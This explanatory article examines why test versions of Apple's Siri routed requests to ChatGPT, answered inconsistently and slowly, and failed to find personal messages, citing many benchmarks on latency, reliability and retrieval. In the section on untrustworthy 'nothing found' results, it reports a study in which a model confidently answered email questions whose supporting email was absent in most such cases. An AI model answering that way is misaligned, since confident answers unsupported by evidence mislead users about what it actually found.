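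If Siri chooses the wrong Apple model, the answer may only be weaker or slower. Sending a personal request to ChatGPT is worse because ChatGPT cannot search the phone.

Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, dated 12 December 2025, explains how Siri decided at that time whether to send a request to ChatGPT. If a user asked for ChatGPT by name, Siri sent it the request. Otherwise, software checked whether ChatGPT "might have useful results", and if so, Siri offered to send the request. Users could turn off this confirmation so that Siri could send requests without asking.

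Apple's wording describes a check for whether ChatGPT could help, not whether Siri could do the job itself. ChatGPT might have useful results for many requests that the new Siri was supposed to handle. Gurman wrote that the new Siri fell back on its "existing integration" with ChatGPT. If the February test versions kept the old check while Siri's own abilities grew, Siri would naturally hand over some requests needlessly, though this is an inference.

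A badly set confidence score could have the same effect. Suppose the software estimates Siri's chance of handling each request and sends anything below 70% to ChatGPT. If it gives the podcast request 65%, but Siri succeeds with such requests nine times out of ten, most of those transfers are unnecessary. Lowering the threshold would keep those requests with Siri, but also others that it would get wrong. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* (2026) measured this trade-off for reasoning problems that a system could solve with methods that use less or more computation. One router's rate of choosing too little computation fell to 18.0%, but its rate of choosing too much rose to 33.3%.

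For example, the smartwatch assistant, a real product, gave up on a request whenever its confidence fell below a threshold, which happened with 6–7% of all requests. Schneider and colleagues examined 3,030 different utterances that it had given up on. Most were background speech or accidental recordings, but 892 were addressed to the assistant, and 731 of those were clear requests for something it could do. Many were open-ended, such as general knowledge questions and requests for news, while timer requests were less common. The assistant used older software than Siri, and its users were mostly between 60 and 90, so the proportions may be different for Siri.

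Siri might also have tried a request and failed before turning to ChatGPT. The search for Jamie's message could have returned nothing, or a server model could have taken longer than the software allowed. Programmers may have made Siri try another service in such cases because that can seem kinder to the user than an error message. If so, the ChatGPT problem and the trouble with long, complex requests could be the same fault. An early cut-off could also send a request to ChatGPT if the part that mentions Jamie never reaches the router.

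Apple has since stopped Siri from sending requests to ChatGPT on its own. According to Apple's *Turn on ChatGPT on Mac*, Siri AI users must ask for ChatGPT before anything is sent to it, and the option to send requests automatically is unavailable. OpenAI's *Setting up ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence* gives the same rule for the iPhone. In a beta of the Siri app, 9to5Mac found that users could manually switch a conversation to ChatGPT, but ChatGPT had no access to what they had already told Siri.

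This should prevent the fallback Gurman described, but when Siri can't handle a request, the request must now fail in some other way. The Next Web's *Why Apple built a third-party AI system for Siri* (2026) summarised Gurman's own trial of the June beta, in which queries were cancelled and Siri misunderstood requests.

### Why a request can work once and then fail

Language models' replies are often generated with some randomness, so the same podcast request can lead to a search of Jamie's messages on one run and a search of the podcast app for "Jamie" on the next. Engineers can reduce the randomness, but results may still vary if Jamie has sent a new message, the screen shows a different app, or the user says the request a little differently.

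One successful test is therefore weak evidence of reliability. If a request works 90% of the time and each run is independent, it will work three times in a row only 73% of the time. Researchers now often report the share of tasks a system completes in every one of several runs. *BC-Bench* (2026), a test of programming for business software, runs each task five times for this reason. Its formula can also estimate the chance of success in fewer runs in a row. If four of five runs succeed, only 4 of the 10 possible groups of three runs contain no failure, so the estimate for three successes in a row is 40%.

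Much of this work follows τ-bench, a 2024 test in which an AI agent serves simulated customers of an airline or an online shop. As *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) explains, the agent has to hold a conversation, use software tools and obey company rules. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), a research model completed 81.6% of the shop tasks in a later version of the test on a single try, but succeeded in all four of four tries on only 56.1%. The second figure would have been about 44% if the model had been equally likely to fail every task, so it was dependable on some tasks and erratic on others.

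Agents have scored lower in recent tests with harder conversations. In *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), published in October, the simulated customers express emotions, and even the strongest agents succeeded in all three trials on only about a third of the tasks. *AM-Bench* (2026), from the same month, tested requests that leave something out or can be read in more than one way, which is closer to "that podcast". When a requirement was ambiguous, GPT-Sol and GLM-5.3 each succeeded at least once in three runs on 49.0% of tasks, so they would have looked equally good in a demonstration that allowed three attempts. GPT-Sol succeeded in all three runs on 25.5% of tasks, and GLM-5.3 on 31.3%.

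Stronger models still have this problem. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 the difficult task of reconstructing electronic circuits from experiments. In its harder setting, scores from two runs of the same task differed by an average of about 15 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 16 for Claude Opus 5.5. Results can be much steadier on easier tasks. In *Ticket-Bench* (2025), where models booked match tickets, the older GPT-5 succeeded all three times on 91% of the tasks. None of these tests used Siri, and a phone assistant handles both easy and hard requests, so its consistency could fall almost anywhere between these results.

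If Apple's testers try a request ten times, they will miss a fault that affects one request in twenty about 60% of the time. Even after twenty successes in a row, the failure rate could be as high as one in seven. Repeating a request also helps the testers find the cause, if they use the same recording and leave the messages on the phone unchanged. If Siri fails every time with one podcast app, the connection to that app is the likely cause. If it fails on four runs out of twenty, the testers need to compare the transcripts, routes and tool calls from the successful and failed runs.

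## Why answers were slow

Gurman reported that Siri was so sluggish in late 2025 that people working on it expected a delay of months. The problem he described in early 2026 was milder. Siri could take too long and struggled with complex requests. Apple may have made it faster in between, but without timings this is only a guess.

The trouble with complex requests is the more useful clue to why answers were slow, because an assistant that uses tools calls its language model at every step of a task. A three-step request can therefore take about twice as long as a one-step request, even when nothing is broken.

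### Where the seconds go

For the podcast request, the wait starts when the user stops talking and ends when Siri starts to reply. The figures in this table are illustrative, not measurements of Siri.

| Part of the wait | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Deciding that the user has finished speaking | 0.7 |
| First search of the user's data | 0.3 |
| Reading the prompt, in each step | 0.4 |
| Generating output, in each step | 0.8 |
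| Running the action, in each step | 0.2 |
| Starting the spoken reply | 0.3 |

Suppose the model needs three steps. It opens the conversation in which Jamie mentioned the podcast, looks up the episode in the podcast app and tells the app to play it. The total wait is then:

0.7 + 0.3 + 3 × (0.4 + 0.8 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 5.5 seconds

If the first search returns a link to the episode, the model may need only one step, and the wait falls to 2.7 seconds. Each extra step adds 1.4 seconds. A model that opens the wrong conversation and then tries another would take 6.9 seconds to play the right episode. The tester would see a correct but slow answer, so some of the slowness in February could have come from mistakes that Siri fixed before answering.

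Engineers can also save the most time by speeding up the steps. Halving the time the model spends generating output saves 1.2 seconds over three steps, compared with 0.15 seconds from halving the time it takes to start the spoken reply.

Waits of this length occur on real phones. *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice assistant built on a Samsung Galaxy S26 Ultra, using a model with 3 billion parameters. In its ordinary form, the assistant took a median of 5.79 seconds from the end of the user's speech to the first sound of the answer. About one request in a hundred took nearly 20 seconds or more. Many requests needed a web search, and the researchers attributed much of the variation to unstable network delays. Gurman's wording, that Siri "can take too long", would suit an assistant like this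 one, which is usually tolerable and occasionally very slow.

### Reading the prompt and generating the reply

The model's work in each step has two phases, and different parts of the hardware limit them.

The model has to process the whole prompt before it can produce anything. All the text is already there, so the chip can work on many words at once. It fetches a batch of parameters from memory and uses them for every word in the prompt, so this step is limited by how fast the chip can do arithmetic.

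The model then generates its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to fetch the model's active parameters from memory again, and it does only a little arithmetic with them. So memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory can deliver data, limits how fast the model can generate tokens.

*BaseRT* (Waschkowski, Rathnayaka and Wesemann, 2026) measured both phases on Apple's M5 Pro laptop chip. With a 3-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter, its software read a 2,048-token prompt at 4,134 tokens a second and generated 137 tokens a second. At those speeds, reading the prompt takes about half a second and generating 100 tokens about 0.7 seconds. With the same model stored at 8 bits per parameter, which roughly doubles the data to fetch, generation fell to 80 tokens a second but reading was slightly faster.

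Two generations of Apple laptop show the same difference between the speed of the first token and the speed of later ones. The M5 chip has new circuits for the arithmetic that language models use, but only 28% more memory bandwidth than the M4. In tests with 4,096-token prompts, Apple found that the M5 produced the first token 3.3 to 4.1 times as fast as the M4, but later tokens only 19–27% faster.

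More personal context makes the prompt longer, which delays the first word of the answer. *MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report* (2025) gives prompt reading times for a model designed for phones. On the AI accelerator in a Samsung Galaxy S24, a prompt of about 2,000 tokens took 2.0 seconds, 4,000 took 3.4 and 8,000 took 9.8. On the main processor of the newer Galaxy S25, the 8,000-token prompt took more than a minute. Longer prompts also slowed generation on the accelerator, from 31.6 tokens a second to 22.8, because the model refers back to the prompt for each new token. If Siri adds a dozen email threads to the prompt to make sure the right one is included, it may find the answer more often, but every user will wait longer.

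Software can affect speed as much as the chip does. *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the neural processor of a OnePlus 15 phone. One program processed prompts at 1,464 tokens a second and another at 115. But the faster program generated only 23 tokens a second on that processor, while the other reached 56 on the phone's main processor. An early build of Siri could therefore have been many times slower than its hardware allowed. This might explain some of the sluggishness in late 2025, if those versions did much of their work on the phone.

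Heat also slows phones. In *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026), an iPhone 16 Pro generated 819 tokens twenty times, with a one-second rest between runs. The fastest run took 20 seconds and the slowest took 35. The phone was warm by the third run and hot by the seventeenth. Apple's testers may send Siri requests back to back for an hour, which few customers do, so the testers could see delays that customers rarely would.

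### Keeping 20 billion parameters on a phone

Larger models take up more memory and usually generate text more slowly. AFM 3 Core Advanced, Siri AI's larger on-device model, partly avoids these problems by keeping its 20 billion parameters in flash memory, where the phone also stores photos and apps, and loading only 1 to 4 billion at a time into much faster working memory. If each parameter took 4 bits, for example, the whole model would fill 10 gigabytes and the loaded part 0.5 to 2 gigabytes.

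A standard mixture-of-experts model already uses only part of its network for each token, choosing a few from many blocks of parameters called experts. But the next token may need different experts, so the whole model normally has to stay in working memory. According to Apple, flash memory is too slow for swapping experts in and out at every token.

In *Paging the Experts*, Shams (2026) tried this on an iPhone 17 Pro Max with a model of about 35 billion parameters. Each token used 320 blocks, so the phone had to fetch up to 540 mebibytes from flash per token. Even with some experts kept in working memory, it generated roughly two or three tokens a second. At that speed, a 30-token tool call would take 10 to 15 seconds, and the podcast request needs several such calls.

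In AFM 3 Core Advanced, a small part of the model processes each prompt and selects a set of experts. The phone loads these alongside a large group of shared experts that are always active. The model reselects from time to time as it generates, so the phone loads experts once or a few times per answer rather than at every token.

Apple based the design on a technique called instruction-following pruning. Hou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models*, trained a small model to read a prompt and choose which parts of a larger model to keep. They cut a 9-billion-parameter model to 3 billion for each prompt and compared it with ordinary models of both sizes:

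| | Ordinary 3 billion | 9 billion cut to 3 | Ordinary 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 0.36 seconds | 0.47 seconds | 0.85 seconds |
| Planning tool use | 25.2% | 45.4% | 46.5% |
| Coding, average | 34.3% | 42.0% | 44.2% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.8% | 65.5% | 67.8% |

The cut-down model was nearly as fast as the small one and nearly as accurate as the large one. The improvement in planning tool use is the most relevant to Siri, but the score was only 37.5% when the researchers started from a 12-billion-parameter model instead.

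Hou and colleagues found that choosing and loading the parameters added about 0.11 seconds, but they measured this on graphics processors, not with a phone's flash memory. If a phone had to load 1 gigabyte at 2 gigabytes a second, again an illustrative figure, the user would wait another half-second. Siri might also have to load a new set of parameters when the task changes, for example from searching messages to writing a reply. If a set suits the start of an answer but not the rest, quality could suffer until the model chooses another.

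No report says the February test versions used AFM 3 Core Advanced. The model affects how fast Siri AI is on the newest iPhones, but it is unlikely to explain the slow answers Bloomberg's sources saw.

### On the phone or on a server

A model on the phone needs no network connection and never waits behind other people's requests, but it has to be small to be quick. On the M5 Pro, a laptop chip, Waschkowski and colleagues' software ran a 27-billion-parameter model that read 497 tokens a second and generated 18. At those speeds, each step with a 2,048-token prompt and 100 tokens of output would take nearly ten seconds, and a phone would probably take longer. A server can run larger models on faster hardware, which can save more time than the network adds.

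Two research systems suggest what faster hardware can do. In *Wait for It*, Arora, Lodha and Siddharth (2026) sent speech to Google's cloud services, had the Gemini 2.5 Flash model write a reply and turned it back into speech. The round trip averaged about 2.0 seconds. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) ran an 8-billion-parameter model on a powerful desktop graphics card and averaged 1.5 seconds. Both are much faster than the 5.79 seconds on the Galaxy phone, but these systems had easier tasks. Neither had to search the web or carry out actions in apps, and Maslych and colleagues' users pressed a button, so the software did not have to judge when they had finished speaking.

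Apple reportedly planned to run the very large Google-developed model for iOS 26.4's Siri on servers. If the February test versions did so, the long waits probably came from the servers, the network or the number of steps, and a faster iPhone would have helped little.

### Ways to shorten the wait

The simplest remedy is to send easy requests to a smaller model. *GreenBench* (2026) found that a 3-billion-parameter model generated text 2.5 to 4.2 times as fast as one with 9 billion on an M4 Pro chip. But if the small model fails and Siri retries with the large one, the user waits longer than if Siri had started with the large model.

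Software can also avoid reading the same text twice. Siri's standing instructions and list of tools may be identical from one request to the next, and within a task each step repeats most of the previous prompt. The software can save the model's intermediate results for this text in a cache and start reading where the new text begins. *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (Yemets, Yaroshevych and colleagues, 2026) found that this cut the total time by 33% on the third turn of a conversation and by 57% on the ninth.

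This kind of caching should not make answers worse, because the model works from the same text. However, the start of the prompt must stay exactly the same. If the prompt opens with the current time, for instance, the software can reuse almost nothing after it. The cache also takes up memory. Yemets and colleagues calculated that one 4-billion-parameter model needs 144 mebibytes of cache for 1,024 tokens and 4.5 gibibytes for 32,768, which is a lot for a phone. Apple (2025) made the cache in its earlier on-device model 37.5% smaller by having the last three-eighths of the network reuse results from the part before it, which also produced the first token sooner.

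Faster methods can make answers less accurate. Yemets and colleagues tried discarding between half and three-quarters of the cached results, which made some long requests up to 1.75 times as fast on Apple chips. They did not test whether the answers got worse. In the podcast request, the discarded part might include the message with Jamie's link. If Siri reuses saved search results, it could also play last week's recommendation after Jamie has sent a new one.

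Another popular method, speculative decoding, has a fast program guess several tokens ahead so the main model can check them together. In published tests on server hardware, answers came two to six times as fast. Yemets and colleagues tried six versions on two Apple computers, and all six made the whole request slower, by 3% to 34%. A method that speeds up Apple's server models may therefore not speed up the ones on the phone.

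Siri can save time by running searches in parallel. If messages, mail and notes each take 0.3 seconds to search, searching them together takes about 0.3 seconds instead of 0.9. But the results still have to go into the prompt, and three sets of candidates take the model longer to process than one and give it more chances to pick the wrong item. Steps that depend on each other can't run in parallel. For example, Siri can't look up the episode until it has identified the podcast Jamie meant.

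A bolder approach is to start searching while the user is still talking. Jung and colleagues' system uses the partial transcript to predict which web searches the request will need, and adds any results to the prompt when the user finishes. This cut the median wait from 5.79 to 4.60 seconds. It also raised the system's score for using searches correctly from 44.8% to 60.6%, perhaps because a small model does better when the relevant facts are already in its prompt.

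The guesses were less useful when people changed their minds. In 24 test requests with corrections, late changes of topic and similar traps, the system started 21 early searches and used none of them. When acting on a guess, it runs only tools that look things up, so a mistake can waste a search but can't change an alarm. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) also proposes a special procedure for sensitive tool calls and for calls based on an incomplete request.

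This would save little time on the podcast request. Jung and colleagues' system normally waits for six words before its first guess, and "Play that podcast that Jamie recommended" has only six. So the search could overlap only with the pause in which Siri decides that the user has finished, which would save 0.3 of the 5.5 seconds in the worked example.

### How long people will wait

People expect quick replies in conversation. Arora and colleagues cite research that found an average gap of about 0.24 seconds between speakers in English. Almost no assistant that runs a search can match that, so the practical question is when a delay starts to bother people.

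Maslych and colleagues tested response delays with 54 people in virtual reality, who talked to characters that answered after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. In the conversations where nothing filled the silence, people rated the characters as less responsive with each increase in delay. They also found the characters less competent, and were less willing to talk to them again, at 6.5 seconds than at 1.5. Engagement fell significantly between 4 and 6.5 seconds. Thirty-one people chose a character that had answered in 1.5 seconds as their favourite, and 33 chose a 6.5-second character as their least favourite.

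The 5.5-second example falls in the range where these ratings were getting worse. But the participants, mostly young adults at a university, were chatting with characters who looked human, and people may judge a phone differently. The task probably matters too, because five seconds is a long time to wait for a timer but less time than it would take to find Jamie's podcast by hand.

Slower text answers can even seem better. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people used a typed assistant for writing and advice. The assistant began to answer after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and the same model wrote all the replies. People rated the 2-second answers as less thoughtful and less useful than the slower ones, and many took the delay as a sign that the AI was deliberating. Siri is unlikely to benefit in this way when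 asked to play a podcast, because the user wants an action rather than a considered opinion.

If Siri can't answer faster, it can still speak while the user waits. In an experiment by Maslych and colleagues, some characters made a thinking gesture and said a phrase such as "Hmm, let's see..." during the wait. People rated these characters as more responsive when the wait was 4 or 6.5 seconds, but not as significantly more competent. A loading icon with a sound made no significant difference.

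*NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026), a voice model that can use tools, lets developers write a message for each tool, which the assistant speaks as soon as the model calls that tool. Developers can leave the message out for fast tools and make it longer for slow ones, but a message that runs longer than the tool call adds to the delay it was meant to hide. The message also has to be true when the user hears it. Siri can say "Checking Jamie's messages" while it searches, but not "Playing Jamie's podcast", because the search may find nothing.

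## Finding the right message or email

If Siri's search finds the right message 80% of the time, and its model then reads that message correctly 90% of the time, users get the right answer 72% of the time. The feature can therefore fail on more than one request in four even when each step does well in its own tests.

Gurman didn't say what was wrong with the search through personal data in February. Apple has since explained parts of the search to app developers in sessions from its June 2026 conference, but these describe Siri AI and may not apply to the February test versions.

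### From a message to an answer

Before the user asks for anything, apps add their messages, emails and events to an index, which lets software find items without reading through all of them. When the model starts a search, the search software collects candidates from the index, ranks them and returns the top few.

Apple has documented the indexing in the most detail. Apple's *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas* defines an "app entity" as a structured description of an item inside an app, such as a message, photo or calendar event. The description covers what the item is, how to identify it and which properties matter, such as title, date or text. Developers also match each entity to an app schema, a standard description of a kind of content, so that Siri can tell a message from a photo.

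Developers can then add their entities to the phone's semantic index, which finds items by meaning as well as by exact words. Apple demonstrates this with UnicornChat, an invented messaging app whose contacts include Flare. If a user asks for "the messages with Flare about movies", Siri can find messages that mention film titles, even if they don't contain the word "movies".

Siri also has to match the user's words to real items, a step Apple calls entity resolution. When someone says "Open UnicornChat with Glow", Siri has to find the contact named Glow and fill in the contact's name and identifier for the app. In the podcast request, it has to match both "Jamie", a contact, and "that podcast", a title or link somewhere in a conversation.

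Some content never enters the index because there is too much of it, it changes too often or it is stored on a server. The sample music app in Apple (2026), a session on advanced features, indexes playlists but not songs, for example. Apple describes two other routes for such content. An app can receive a structured query from Siri and find the matches itself, or it can show the results on its own search screen. A simpler query gives the app only the user's words. Apple warns that this query comes without semantic understanding, and its sample code looks for contacts whose names contain those words. A messaging app that relied on a query like this could find a message containing "podcast" when the user says that word, but miss it when the user asks for "that show about shipwrecks".

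### Measuring similarity

To search by meaning, software first uses a neural network to turn each piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Engineers train the network so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software then compares the request's list, *a*, with each message's list, *b*, often by cosine similarity:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top part multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. The bottom part divides by the lengths of the two lists, so only their direction counts. The highest possible score is 1.

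Real embeddings often have more than a thousand numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the podcast request becomes (0.8, 0.6) and the message "You have to hear this show about shipwrecks" becomes (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, so the similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, a high score even though the message doesn't contain the word "podcast". If "Running late, sorry" becomes (−0.6, 0.8), its similarity to the request is 0.

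Embeddings are less good at telling names apart. "Jamie recommended a podcast" and "Amy recommended a podcast" mean almost the same thing, so their embeddings are likely to be close. Keyword search gives extra weight to rare words such as names but, unlike embeddings, it can't connect "show" with "podcast".

Keyword search and embeddings therefore succeed on different requests. *LINE Conversation History Retrieval for Personal Memory RAG* (Hattori, 2026) tested both on 358,896 real messages from one person's account on LINE, a Japanese messaging app. Hattori grouped the messages into 22,329 passages and wrote 100 questions with the help of an AI tool. Keyword search put a passage that answered the question among its top five results for 65 questions, and embeddings did so for 61. Both methods succeeded on 45 questions, while only keyword search succeeded on another 20 and only embeddings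 on another 16.

Combining the two scores raised the average share of correct passages in the top five to 69.7%, compared with 58.4% for the best single method, but the top five contained no correct passage for 22 of the 100 questions. Hattori chose the best of 126 combinations using the same 100 questions, so the result would probably be somewhat worse on new questions.

Keyword search can look much better than it did here if the questions are precise. *EnronQA* (Ryan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested search on 103,638 emails that became public during an investigation of the energy company Enron. Keyword search had the right email in its top five results for 87.5% of questions, compared with 54.1% for ColBERT, a neural search method. The paper attributes this to names and events that appeared in both the questions and the emails. Each question also had to be specific enough to pick out one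 email from ten similar ones, and a request like "that podcast that Jamie recommended" would probably not pass that check.

People also ask indirectly for what they want. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) reworded 400 of the Enron questions without changing the information requested. Adding chatter and hedging cut the share of correct answers by 26 percentage points with keyword search, but by only 3 points with a search method that had learned how much weight to give each word.

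An assistant can use its language model to turn a rambling request into a short query before searching, but the model has to be good at it. When Ryan and colleagues tried this with keyword search, rewrites by a small model with 8 billion parameters lowered the share of right emails in the top five from 87.5% to 82.5%, while rewrites by GPT-4o raised it slightly, to 88.5%. A phone that uses its smallest model for this step could therefore make its search worse.

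### Searching for Jamie's podcast

Suppose Jamie sent the podcast in March, with the words "You have to hear this" and a link. The message doesn't contain the word "podcast", and the link may be a string of letters and digits with no title, so an index of the message text alone would have little to match.

The messages around it can help. Perhaps the user had just written "I need something to listen to on the train", and Jamie later asked, "Did you ever try that podcast?" This is one reason to index stretches of conversation and not just single messages. Hattori's passages contained up to 42 messages, and he started a new one wherever a conversation paused for more than three hours. Keyword search found 42.7% of the right passages when it used only the original text, and 58.4% when he added an AI-written summary of each passage. (His keyword search ignored many Japanese characters, which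 may have put the original text at a disadvantage.)

The phone could also look up the title of the linked item and index that. Apple has planned for requests that refer to links. In one of its examples, "Play that playlist Glow sent me", a music app can accept a web address instead of a search phrase. This helps only after Siri has found the message with the link.

The name can also be a problem, because the user may know two people called Jamie, or Jamie may have sent the link from a work address that isn't on the contact card. Apple says Siri may show a list of similarly named contacts when it is unsure whom a user wants to message. Apps can help reduce this uncertainty by reporting what people do in the app itself, such as sending a message, so that Siri can learn from it. For a search, Siri could look through messages from both Jamies and ask which one the user meant only if each had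 recommended a podcast.

Deciding when to ask is hard even for good models. In *iPrefBench*, Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading AI agents 130 incomplete requests across 26 iPhone apps. Each missing detail was either in the user's history of 3,051 past events or known only to the user, so the agent had to look it up or ask. The agents were substantially better at carrying out tasks than at fitting them to the user.

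In Gurman's version, the request is to search *old* text messages. This adds a third difficulty, because "old" could mean last month or five years ago. Search software often favours recent items, which is sensible for "When is my meeting?" but wrong for a search of old messages.

Tests can miss this problem because most requests don't need anything old. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 27,218 messages from ten people's real conversations with an AI companion. A search limited to the latest messages succeeded in 95.9% of all cases. When the right message was far back, typically by more than 2,000 messages, the same search succeeded in just 2.2% of cases.

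### Why ranking needs more than similarity

A ranking formula can give separate weights to similarity, sender and date. In this made-up example, similarity counts for 60% of the score, a match with the sender for 30% and recency for 10%:

| Message | Similarity | From Jamie | Recency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamie, in March: "You have to hear this", with a link | 0.55 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.66 |
| Jamie, last week: "Did you ever try that podcast?" | 0.85 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
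| Amy, yesterday: "Best podcast I've heard all year" | 0.90 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Ranked by similarity alone, Amy's message would come first and the message with the link would come last. Giving weight to the sender moves both of Jamie's messages above Amy's, but the top result still has no link. To find the link, Siri would have to read further down the list or open the conversation around the top result.

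The order also depends heavily on the weights. If sender and recency each counted for 20%, Amy's message would score 0.74 and the one with the link 0.59. A search that returned only two messages would then leave out the right one.

Engineers could instead make the software consider only messages from Jamie. This works well when Siri has identified the right person. But if speech recognition heard "Amy", or the link came from an address that the phone doesn't connect with Jamie, the filter would remove the right message. With a weighted score, Siri might still find it.

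Apple has not published its ranking method. Its developer sessions mention some information that could affect the order, such as reports of what people do in apps. Cassinelli's *Entity Enhancements* lists another new feature, RelevantEntities, that lets apps tell Siri which data is relevant. But Apple doesn't say how much each of these counts or how Siri treats a word like "old", so outsiders can't work out why it picked one message over another.

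### How errors combine

The calculation at the start of this section multiplies two probabilities:

0.80 (right item found) × 0.90 (read correctly once found) = 0.72

This calculation assumes that the model never answers correctly without the right item. Of the 28 wrong answers in every 100, 20 come from search errors and 8 from reading errors. Perfect reading would raise accuracy from 72% to 80%, while improving search from 80% to 90% would raise it to 81%.

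Real results follow the same pattern. Chen and colleagues' search returned the right email in its top five results for 93.5% of their 400 questions in the original wording, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra answered 92.8% of the questions correctly. Their counts imply 29 wrong answers. The search had missed the right email in 20 of these, and the model had it in its prompt in the other 9. The model also answered about six questions correctly without the expected email, perhaps because another email contained the same fact.

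The studies differ in how much data they searched:

| Study | Data searched | Right item in top five | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan and colleagues | 103,638 emails from 150 inboxes | 87.5% | 81.2% (GPT-4o) |
| Chen and colleagues | One inbox at a time, typically 273 emails | 93.5% | 92.8% (GPT-5.6 Terra) |
| Hattori | One person's 358,896 chat messages | 78% | Not tested |

The search works best with small inboxes and precise questions. A phone with ten years of texts is more like Hattori's archive, where the search failed more than three times as often as in Chen and colleagues' test.

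Siri needs more than one message or email to answer some questions. To answer "When should I leave to pick up Mom?", it may need the airline's email and a text in which she says she has a suitcase to collect. If the search finds each one 80% of the time, independently of the other, it finds both only 64% of the time. If Siri then reads the two correctly 90% of the time, its answer is right about 58% of the time.

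In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in real search systems. Searches by similarity find at least one relevant passage far more reliably than they find all the passages a question needs. Hattori saw this in his messages too, where his combined search found no correct passage for 8 of the 17 questions about trends or long-running activities, compared with 14 of the other 83.

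Banerjee and colleagues also found that cutting documents into passages can remove details such as the author and date. If a passage says "I loved this one" but no longer includes Jamie's name, the search can't use the sender to rank it. Apple's message entities can reduce this problem by keeping the author as a separate property.

### Missing, outdated and misread items

If a user asks when Mom's flight lands and Siri gives the wrong time, the error could have several causes, and engineers have to fix each one differently. The airline's latest email may be missing from the search results. Siri may have found an outdated email, sent before the airline changed the flight. Or it may have found the right email but misread it, giving the departure time instead of the arrival time.

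An item can be missing because the search ranked it too low or because it was never in the index. Apple's *Code-along* (2026), a session in which an engineer connects a sample calendar app to Siri, calls adding items to the index "easy to miss". The app must describe an event as an entity, submit it to the index, submit it again whenever the user changes it, and remove it when the user deletes it. If the developer forgets either of those last two steps, Siri may give the old time for a meeting that has moved or find a meeting that no longer exists.

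A model can struggle with facts that change, even with a perfect index. *P-ContextBench* (Brown, Bari and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on invented messages and calendars for 100 people. Each person's complete records were in the prompt, so failed searches could not explain the errors. The strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 94.8% on questions about facts from a single app and 72.9% on questions about things that had changed. It earned full marks in all three runs on about 85% of the single-app questions and 31% of the questions about changes.

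In 81% of the errors on changed facts, the model's answer left out part of the current situation. A Siri with this weakness might tell a user that Mom had changed her flight but leave out that she now lands at a different airport. In about 10% of the errors, the answer got the current situation wrong. The models rarely just repeated the old fact.

A model can misread emails in several ways. Chen and colleagues examined 118 answers to the original and reworded questions that a grader had marked wrong even though the right email was in the prompt. In 54 of them, the model gave a wrong detail or attached a real one to the wrong person or event. In another 24, it answered from one of the other emails the search returned.

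### Why "nothing found" is hard to trust

When the right email is missing, the best response is usually to say so. Chen and colleagues found 237 failures in which the email had never reached the model. Although they had told the model to use only the information in the emails, it answered confidently in 176 of these cases (74%) and reported the information missing in only 55.

An assistant that always admitted when its search found nothing would still mislead people whenever the search missed a message that exists. Users mostly ask for things they remember, so suppose that 95 of every 100 requests are about a message that exists and 5 are about one that doesn't. If the search misses 20% of the real messages, the assistant will report "nothing found" 24 times, and 19 of those reports will be wrong. If the search misses only 5%, about half of the reports will be wrong.

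The problem is worst while the index is incomplete. Apple tells developers that an app may have to index its items again, and until it finishes, the search can't distinguish a message that doesn't exist from one that hasn't been indexed yet. If installing a new test build also made the phone rebuild its index, Apple's employees could have seen more failed searches in February than ordinary users would.

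Siri could make its answer more useful by saying what it had searched. If it said "I found no podcast from Jamie in Messages, but I haven't finished indexing Mail," the user would know to look in Mail or try again later.

### Can a longer prompt replace search?

An assistant could skip the search by putting all of a user's messages in the prompt, but many people have too many to fit, even though some models can now read a million characters or more at once. Hattori's passages add up to about 14 million characters, including some overlap. Even when all the messages fit, the long prompt would delay the answer.

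Giving a model the full chat history doesn't necessarily produce better answers either. *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (Hayashi and Shin, 2026) tested models on 180 multiple-choice questions about invented users whose chat histories averaged 157,000 characters. Claude Opus 5.5 chose the right answer 54.4% of the time, whether it had the full history or only the 5% of the text most similar to the request. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 43.3% with the full history and 40.6% with the selected text, a difference small enough to be chance.

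Both models did much better when they received only the snippet that contained the answer. Their scores rose to 70.0% and 58.9%, each 15.6 percentage points higher than with the full history, so the irrelevant text had been lowering their scores. But the search found the relevant evidence for only 61% of the questions, partly because requests often share few words with the text they depend on. For example, the best morning routine for someone may depend on an earlier remark about working night shifts.

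Ryan and colleagues found a similar advantage for search in 2025, using a much weaker model. The model answered 79% of questions correctly with 1,000 facts from the Enron emails in its prompt, and 89% when a search first picked out the 100 most relevant facts.

Long prompts avoid some of search's failures. Banerjee and colleagues point out that a model with the complete documents can connect distant passages and identify who wrote them and when. But their comparison favours long prompts, because they made sure the prompt contained every necessary article, while the search had to find those articles among 609.

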